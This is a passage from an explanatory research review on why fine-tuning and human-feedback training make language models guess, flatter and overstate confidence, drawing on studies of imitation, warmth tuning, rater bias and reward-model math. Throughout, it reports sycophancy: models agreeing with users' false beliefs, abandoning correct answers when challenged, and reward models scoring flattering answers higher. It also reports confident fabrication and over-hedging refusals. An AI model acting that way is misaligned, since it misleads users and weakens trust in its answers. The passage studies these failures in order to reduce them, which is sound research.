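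On tests with known answers, however, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These tests included Natural Questions (factual questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HumanEval (programming). Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, whereas starting from a larger base model did. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy reproduced ChatGPT's layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

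Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and that raters without expertise or much time can miss the errors. This is probably right, but the evidence is indirect because the factual tests used different questions from the ones the crowd workers saw. The tests therefore don't show how many of the highly rated answers were false.

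Narrower imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and tuning on these brought the copies close to ChatGPT's accuracy on the real test. So few examples can't have contained most of the answers, so the copies more likely learned to give the short factual replies that score well on the test, using facts from pre-training. Example answers can therefore improve factual scores, even though general conversations didn't here.

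### The argument that examples teach guessing

A model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers learns from a source with more knowledge than it has. Leo Gao had already argued in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that this is a problem for imitation in general. When a model imitates a person who acts confidently on knowledge the model lacks, it learns to guess and to act on the guess with the same confidence. Conversely, imitating someone less informed teaches a model not to use knowledge it has.

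John Schulman of OpenAI applied the argument to assistants in a talk in April 2023. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote it out the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), limiting it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. Training on an example teaches the model to answer from what it knows if it already knows the answer. If it doesn't, training still pushes it to produce that answer, and if the model generalises from this, it learns to make things up. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows.

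Two trivia questions from a later experiment illustrate this. When asked who founded Science of Mind, the base model PaLM 2-S reliably and correctly answers Ernest Holmes. If it gives this answer a probability of 90%, the loss on the example is only 0.11, and the model has little left to learn from it except to answer when asked a question. When asked where Benedict is located, the model guesses Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but the reference answer is Hubbard County. Suppose the model puts 60% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 40% evenly over 400 places, including Hubbard County. Hubbard County then gets 0.1%, and the loss is 6.91.

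Memorising the answer would bring this loss close to zero but wouldn't help with any other question. The model can also reduce the loss by no longer saying "I don't know". If the 60% probability of that response is spread evenly over the 400 places, the probability of Hubbard County rises from 0.1% to 0.25% and the loss falls to 5.99, although the model has learned nothing about Benedict. This change also lowers the loss on every other example whose answer the model doesn't know, so it, rather than the memorised answer, is likely to carry over to new questions.

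Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning as the remedy, because it gives wrong guesses low scores, provided that the judge recognises them. Goldberg also expected models trained to copy ChatGPT to learn to make up answers to questions that ChatGPT could answer and they couldn't, and to decline questions that they could answer and ChatGPT couldn't.

One reader commented under Goldberg's post that InstructGPT was counter-evidence, because its supervised version made up less information than either the base model or the final one. But those figures come from tasks that Goldberg's argument excludes, such as summarising a supplied text. Another reader objected that training which adjusts all of a model's weights might simply teach it the new facts, though how easily it does so has to be tested by experiment.

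### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S with trivia built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first checked what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

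A fact counted as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and maybe known if it was right with only some of them. A fact was weakly known if the most probable answer was never right but at least one randomly sampled answer was, and unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. Unknown facts made up 36% of the questions. The method seems to have identified them well, because even after tuning the model got at most 3.2% of the test questions about unknown facts right.

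Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Stopping there made the unknown examples nearly harmless, since removing them hardly changed the result. The damage came with longer training, which the researchers continued for 50 passes. Some of their training sets held only one category of fact:

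| Facts in the training examples | Accuracy at the early stop | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, early stop to 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% to 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% to 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% to 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% to 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model missed 44% of questions that it had answered correctly with every prompt before tuning. A simple formula summarises the runs that mixed known and unknown facts:

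accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. Learning the unknown half of a training set should therefore lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The results partly support the superficial view. The model learned new facts slowly, as that view implies. But tuning on maybe-known facts worked better than tuning on highly known ones, mainly because it raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9%. Both sets taught the same format, so the choice of examples also affected how well the model could retrieve maybe-known facts.

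The evidence for Schulman and Goldberg's argument is mixed. Training on unknown examples did harm even on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, which a general habit of guessing could explain. But such a habit requires no new facts and should appear early, whereas the harm grew as the model memorised the unknown answers. Goldberg had expected that memorisation to be harmless. It is also unclear why a habit of guessing would make a model forget what it knew about Ernest Holmes.

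The accuracy figures also can't show whether a model guesses more than before, because every set in the table taught it to answer every question. In one further run, Gekhman and colleagues used the set that was half unknown, but replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Unlike with the original labels, this accuracy didn't fall with longer training. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for the original labels. Whether the model guessed or declined thus depended on how the example answers handled facts it didn't know, as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted.

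### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), with similar results. In the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

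Kaplan and colleagues then asked why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown fact should do similar harm. If the model were running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should depend on the number of new facts. They invented facts about entities with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and about entities named with random codes. Forgetting rose sharply with the number of facts about realistic names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting.

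This suggests interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. It is strong evidence against lack of room as the explanation, but weaker evidence against guessing, since a model might learn to guess only when a question contains a random code. The test also covers only facts the model knew before tuning, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with facts it didn't know.

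Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, in which tuned models met unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that their training examples had given to unfamiliar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another effect, in which the answers a model learns from new facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Models may well both forget some of what they knew and guess at what they didn't know.

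Ordinary instruction data seems to do less damage than these trivia sets. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction collection in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts ended at 79.5%, slightly below the base model's 82.0%. Versions of the tuning that limited how much the model could change ended at 85% to 86%, so instruction tuning can also make known facts easier to retrieve.

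Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, looked at long answers, where one example may contain dozens of claims. They split 3,468 example answers into single claims, quizzed the base model Qwen 3 4B on each, and removed the claims that it couldn't recall consistently, about a fifth of those that required knowledge. They then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people:

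| | Original examples | Unknown claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that Wikipedia supported | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Supported share of claims | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Supported claims fell by half, so the model became more reliable largely by making fewer claims. Removing the unknown claims may not be the only cause, because the rewriting also turned some examples into refusals, and the model could have learned to refuse from those. Even so, the result agrees with that of the "I don't know" run and comes from a more realistic task. Meta had already adopted the general idea for Llama 3. According to Gekhman and colleagues, its developers matched the instruction examples to what the model had learned in pre-training.

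### Changing only the tone

If tuning mostly teaches a manner of answering, it matters whether that manner affects accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this by changing the tone of example answers while trying to keep their content the same. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and the figures below come from that version.

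The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation but the same meaning and facts. They then tuned five finished assistants (Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies. The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and requests that invite conspiracy theories (Disinfo).

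Warm versions made more errors than the original models on all four tests. The average increase was 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models' error rates on these tests had ranged from 4% to 35%. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate the overall effect at 7.43 points. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase for plain questions on any of the four tests.

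The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question included a sentence expressing sadness, and to 11 points when it included a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". A public summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), released under the same title, uses the TruthfulQA question about stopping a heart attack by coughing as an example. Most models reject the idea, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

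Several controls make it likely that warmth itself was responsible:

- The researchers tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and neutral. Error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further tuning alone doesn't explain the damage. The 2025 version had this control for only two models.
- Warm models gave shorter answers, but after an adjustment for length the effect was still 6.99 points.
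- Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely moved, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models had mostly kept their knowledge and were using it differently in conversation.
- Telling an unmodified model to be warm also tended to raise errors, though less and not as consistently.

The rewriting is the study's weakest point, because the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections to make them sound kinder, the models would have learned from altered content as well as altered tone. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that cold and warm replies may also differ in ways other than warmth. They add that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining emotion, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice.

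Accuracy could fall in this experiment even if no example contained a false statement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind, so warmth and agreement tend to occur together in human text. A model trained to sound warm may then also learn to agree. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. All five models had been through post-training before the experiment, so the link between warmth and agreement could have come from either human text or raters' preferences.

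## What people reward when they compare answers

Ibrahim and colleagues left open whether models link warmth with agreement because the two occur together in human text or because raters rewarded them together. Other researchers have studied the raters by comparing their judgments with careful fact-checks, searching large collections of comparisons for patterns, and varying the tone or length of answers. Raters generally favour correct answers, but they also favour confident, long and agreeable ones, and they overlook many factual errors.

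### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, misreporting of a supplied text, repetition, and refusal of a reasonable request.

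A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misreporting lowered it much less. Training a model on such scores would therefore tend to penalize it more for declining a question than for answering it wrongly.

The workers who checked for errors were not reliable either, although the researchers had told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. As an attention test, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, which do not depend on the prompt. Their bad first impression had probably affected their other judgments.

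To test whether tone hides errors, Hosking and colleagues placed instructions in front of the prompts that the raters could not see. One told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, and another told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The researchers fact-checked some of the answers themselves and left out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
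|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' figure is about a fifth of the researchers' for ordinary answers, less than a tenth for assertive ones and more than half for cautious ones. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers thought they contained more. Instructions to use simple or complex language made little difference to what the workers marked.

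The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. They also knew what they were testing. The crowd figures combine several workers' verdicts on each answer, so an error that only one worker noticed would usually not be counted. Even so, assertive wording halved the number of errors that workers marked, and the researchers' fact-checks showed no sign that the real number fell.

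Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since a good answer may simply sound more assured. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores slightly, and asking for caution produced the lowest-rated answers, though nearly a quarter of those were refusals.

### Length, formatting and tone

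Raters can also see the length and layout of an answer without checking anything in it. Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, shows how much these features count. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, the one that reward models also use. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind the site, explains how adding the style of the answers to the formula changes the ranking. For length alone, the formula becomes

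P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z)

Here s is a model's strength and γ is the weight of length. The term z is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length and then rescaled, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. With all of these terms in the formula, length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on this scale would win 56% of the votes.

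The correction moved some models a long way and left others where they were:

| Model | Rank before and after, all prompts | Rank before and after, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini apparently owed part of their popularity to presentation. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. An answer may be longer and better because it spells out its reasoning, and correcting for length would then lower the model's score unfairly. Corrected votes still don't measure accuracy, because voters can miss errors.

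In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the same analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, without adjusting for which models wrote them. With all factors included, tone had a much smaller weight than length (0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.238 for length), and emoji had almost no effect. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose answers were more sober, rose.

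Developers can also exploit such votes without training on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on the Arena and selective reporting of the scores. A developer that tests several versions and publishes the most popular one selects for whatever voters like, including length and cheerfulness.

Votes on finished answers can't fully separate length from quality, so Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In one experiment, each answer came in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths: a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short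 one (24 to 34 words) or no explanation (about 9 words).

Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this ability is how often a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 59% to 60%, while the probabilities the models computed scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

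Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but the size of the overestimate wouldn't be the same in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

### Agreement with the user

A rater may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. All five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

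To see whether raters had rewarded this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, more authoritative or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

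Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's fitted weight. The regression predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of comparisons not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what such a model can learn from these choices.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, although in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted more. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature raised the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. If truthfulness and agreement both had that weight, a true answer that contradicts the user and a false one that agrees would be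 equally likely to win, all else being equal.

These weights depend on GPT-4's judgments of which answer was more truthful. Where GPT-4 missed an error, the regression could attribute the false answer's success to truthfulness.

A 2026 study from Meta looked at when agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that a model should agree with a user who is right. They used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries:

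| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

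Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is justified. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where raters favored agreement more strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Their main breakdown also has no row for false factual claims, which matter most for truthfulness. They add that even appropriate rewards could teach a model the wrong lesson, because if most users in the data are right, the model can learn that agreement is rewarded without learning to check whether the user is right.

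The rater's role might explain part of the difference between the collections. Chatbot Arena voters bring their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF crowd workers were paid to play the part of a user. The collections also differ in their models and prompts, so this is a guess. Experiments have tested more directly how people rate replies that take their side.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

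Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right (by 62% for imagined disputes and 25% for real ones) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 28% and 10%). Such disputes have no factual answer, and nobody established who was at fault in the real ones. The results therefore show that people like replies that take their side, but not that they would accept a false statement about medicine or history because it agreed with them.

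### What reward models learn from raters

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that heat and temperature are the same. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. They strengthened the sycophantic answer by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one an earlier reward model scored highest.

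The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. Part of this must be due to the sycophantic answer's detail rather than its agreement with the user, since the bare correction gave no reasons. The sycophantic answer usually scored below the explained correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers who compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The hardest were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and the researchers warn that a few of the 266 statements may actually be correct. The workers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from finding false arguments convincing, not from being flattered.

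Sharma and colleagues then tested this reward model with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. With ordinary answers and N up to 32, increasing N made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. The reward model did better still when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, so its usual scores had passed over some more accurate answers.

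Selection worked much less well on answers from a model that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have brought this down to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, at least one answer was truthful but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

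The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 had mixed effects. Biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during training. With an older reward model, biased feedback also increased, as did the tendency to adopt users' answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation can amplify even a small bias in the reward, which makes such increases possible.

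Reward models also favour stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers with a known better one and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) to the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. Giving the worse answer a high number and the better answer a low one made the reward models choose the worse answer much more often.

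Raters probably did not teach this preference directly, since the usual comparison data rarely contain confidence scores. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for confident wording. Leng and colleagues also report that models give higher confidence scores after preference training. They say that ordinary reinforcement learning made these scores less accurate, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy narrowed on most tests, partly because accuracy improved.

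Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that these judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a language-model judge whose criteria either stressed or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

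Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, whether they echo users' opinions, and how they respond to personal dilemmas. Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training.

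The training stages affected the three tests differently. Tülu 3's base model abandoned correct answers 59.0% of the time. The rate fell to 50.9% after instruction tuning and 45.1% after preference training, while agreement with users' opinions rose from 72.1% to 84.8% and then to 92.0%.

This is good evidence that the preference stage is not the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it is weaker evidence about human raters. Human raters did not choose the preferred answers for Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 Think, and language models wrote many of the example answers for instruction tuning. Those models had often had preference training, so the examples could have passed on habits that human raters once rewarded. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that earlier stages contributed.

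### Better-equipped raters and clearer instructions

Raters' errors depend a good deal on their knowledge and the task. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants could add almost nothing to the models' answers on exam questions. When they chose answers after reading GPT-3.5's explanation, they got 51% right, against 52% for the model alone. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on those questions. In Hosking and colleagues' study, researchers who checked facts found several times as many errors as crowd workers did in the same kinds of answer. Much of the difference probably came from the researchers taking more care and time, since most of the tasks needed no special expertise.

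Asking raters to look for errors also changes their scores. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from both groups of workers, and the scores from those who had just gone through the list of errors tracked almost every kind of error more closely. A checklist is a cheap way to give accuracy more weight, but it can't help with errors that raters don't notice. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-paid raters or carefully combining several raters' judgments. None of these studies measured how much more truthful a model would become if it were trained on experts' choices.

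People also respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence and "I am sure" raised it, whatever the length of the explanation. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's computed confidence, participants judged the answers' reliability more accurately, though their own exam answers did not improve.

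Developers can ask raters to reward expressions of doubt, but models may then hedge too much, as Ouyang and colleagues suspect happened when InstructGPT hedged about the pumpkin. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to be cautious, and refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%. Rewarding doubt improves accuracy only if raters can tell when the doubt is justified, which requires some idea of whether the answer is right.

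## What theory predicts about training on approval and on test scores

Studies of raters show which answers earn high rewards, but not how much a model will change when developers train it on those rewards, or whether more careful raters would be enough to prevent false answers. Three mathematical analyses address these questions. Each traces false answers to a different weakness: judges who favour agreement, judges who see too little of what the model did, and tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. All three simplify the training process, and some of their conclusions depend heavily on the simplifications.

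### When training amplifies a behaviour

The ideal tuned model, as the first section explained, is the starting model with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β). Write k for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. The tuned model's rate of agreement is then

E[g · exp(kr)] / Z, where Z = E[exp(kr)]

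and both averages run over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting rate, E[g], gives a theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove:

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(kr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, E[g · exp(kr)] − E[g] · E[exp(kr)], which is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(kr) than corrections. Since Z is always positive, training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. The derivation doesn't depend on g measuring agreement, so the formula also holds when g measures hedging, length or false statements.

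Suppose the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer gets one more unit of reward than every correction. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the reward to 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for corrections. At k = 1, exp(kr) is 2.718 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. Z is then 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.515, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.718 − 1) = 0.361. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.238, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. It reaches 76% at k = 2 and 98% at k = 5.

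The 0.3 × 0.7 in the covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. This factor is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training barely shifts a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. If the model agrees only 1% of the time, training at k = 1 raises this to 2.7%. But a one-unit gap multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(k), whatever their starting value, so stronger pressure, at k = 5, raises the rate from 1% to 60%.

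In practice, the rewards within each kind of answer vary. At low pressure, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average. At high pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers, which can make agreement move the other way. For example, suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually well explained, earn 4. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 35% at k = 0.5 but falls to 24% at k = 1. Similarly, if a few flattering answers are very persuasive, a reward model that favours corrections on average may still produce a sycophantic model at high pressure.

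Best-of-N sampling follows a similar formula, with the exponential replaced by the answer's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1. If all agreeing answers outscore all corrections, the best of four samples is a correction only when all four samples are corrections. If 30% of answers agree before selection, the selected answer agrees 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time.

### How raters' choices create the reward gap

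Shapira and colleagues connect the reward to the raters through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each comparison, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward gap between the two answers. If it describes them only roughly, one can conclude that the reward favours agreement only when the average log-odds exceeds an allowance for the error of the fit.

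Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still receive a lower average learned reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10%, which are absurd, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the absurd ones lose so heavily that the average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, and the learned reward slightly favours corrections.

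Raters might favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, people should be more biased when they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such judgments produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' judgments. They did not test this, but it would fit the strong preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, where voters ask their own questions.

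### A penalty that cancels the gap

The formula also shows how large a penalty would stop the increase. Let m₁ be the average of exp(kr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. When the user's belief is false, the corrected reward subtracts λ from every agreeing answer, where

λ = max(0, log(m₁ / m₀) / k)

Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by exp(−kλ), which brings their average down to m₀ and keeps agreement at its starting rate. In the example with 30% agreement, m₁ / m₀ is 2.718, so at k = 1 the penalty is 1, equal to the advantage that agreement had. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more than the starting model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. It keeps everything else it learned from the reward, such as which corrections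 are clearer.

The penalty leaves the original 30% in place, since it only prevents an increase. It requires the developer to know, during training, which users are wrong and which answers agree with them. A developer who knows which users are wrong could often reward correct answers directly. Identifying the answers that agree with them needs an automatic detector, and a model trained against a detector can learn to exploit its mistakes. A separate value of λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They did not train a model with either version.

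### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They used questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests, to which Sharma and colleagues had added a tentative wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model generate 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

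The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting answers on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges than for suggestions.

The researchers next split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theorem predicts. This result is less surprising because the same kind of score both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but it shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. A public model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the instruction-tuned model it started from.

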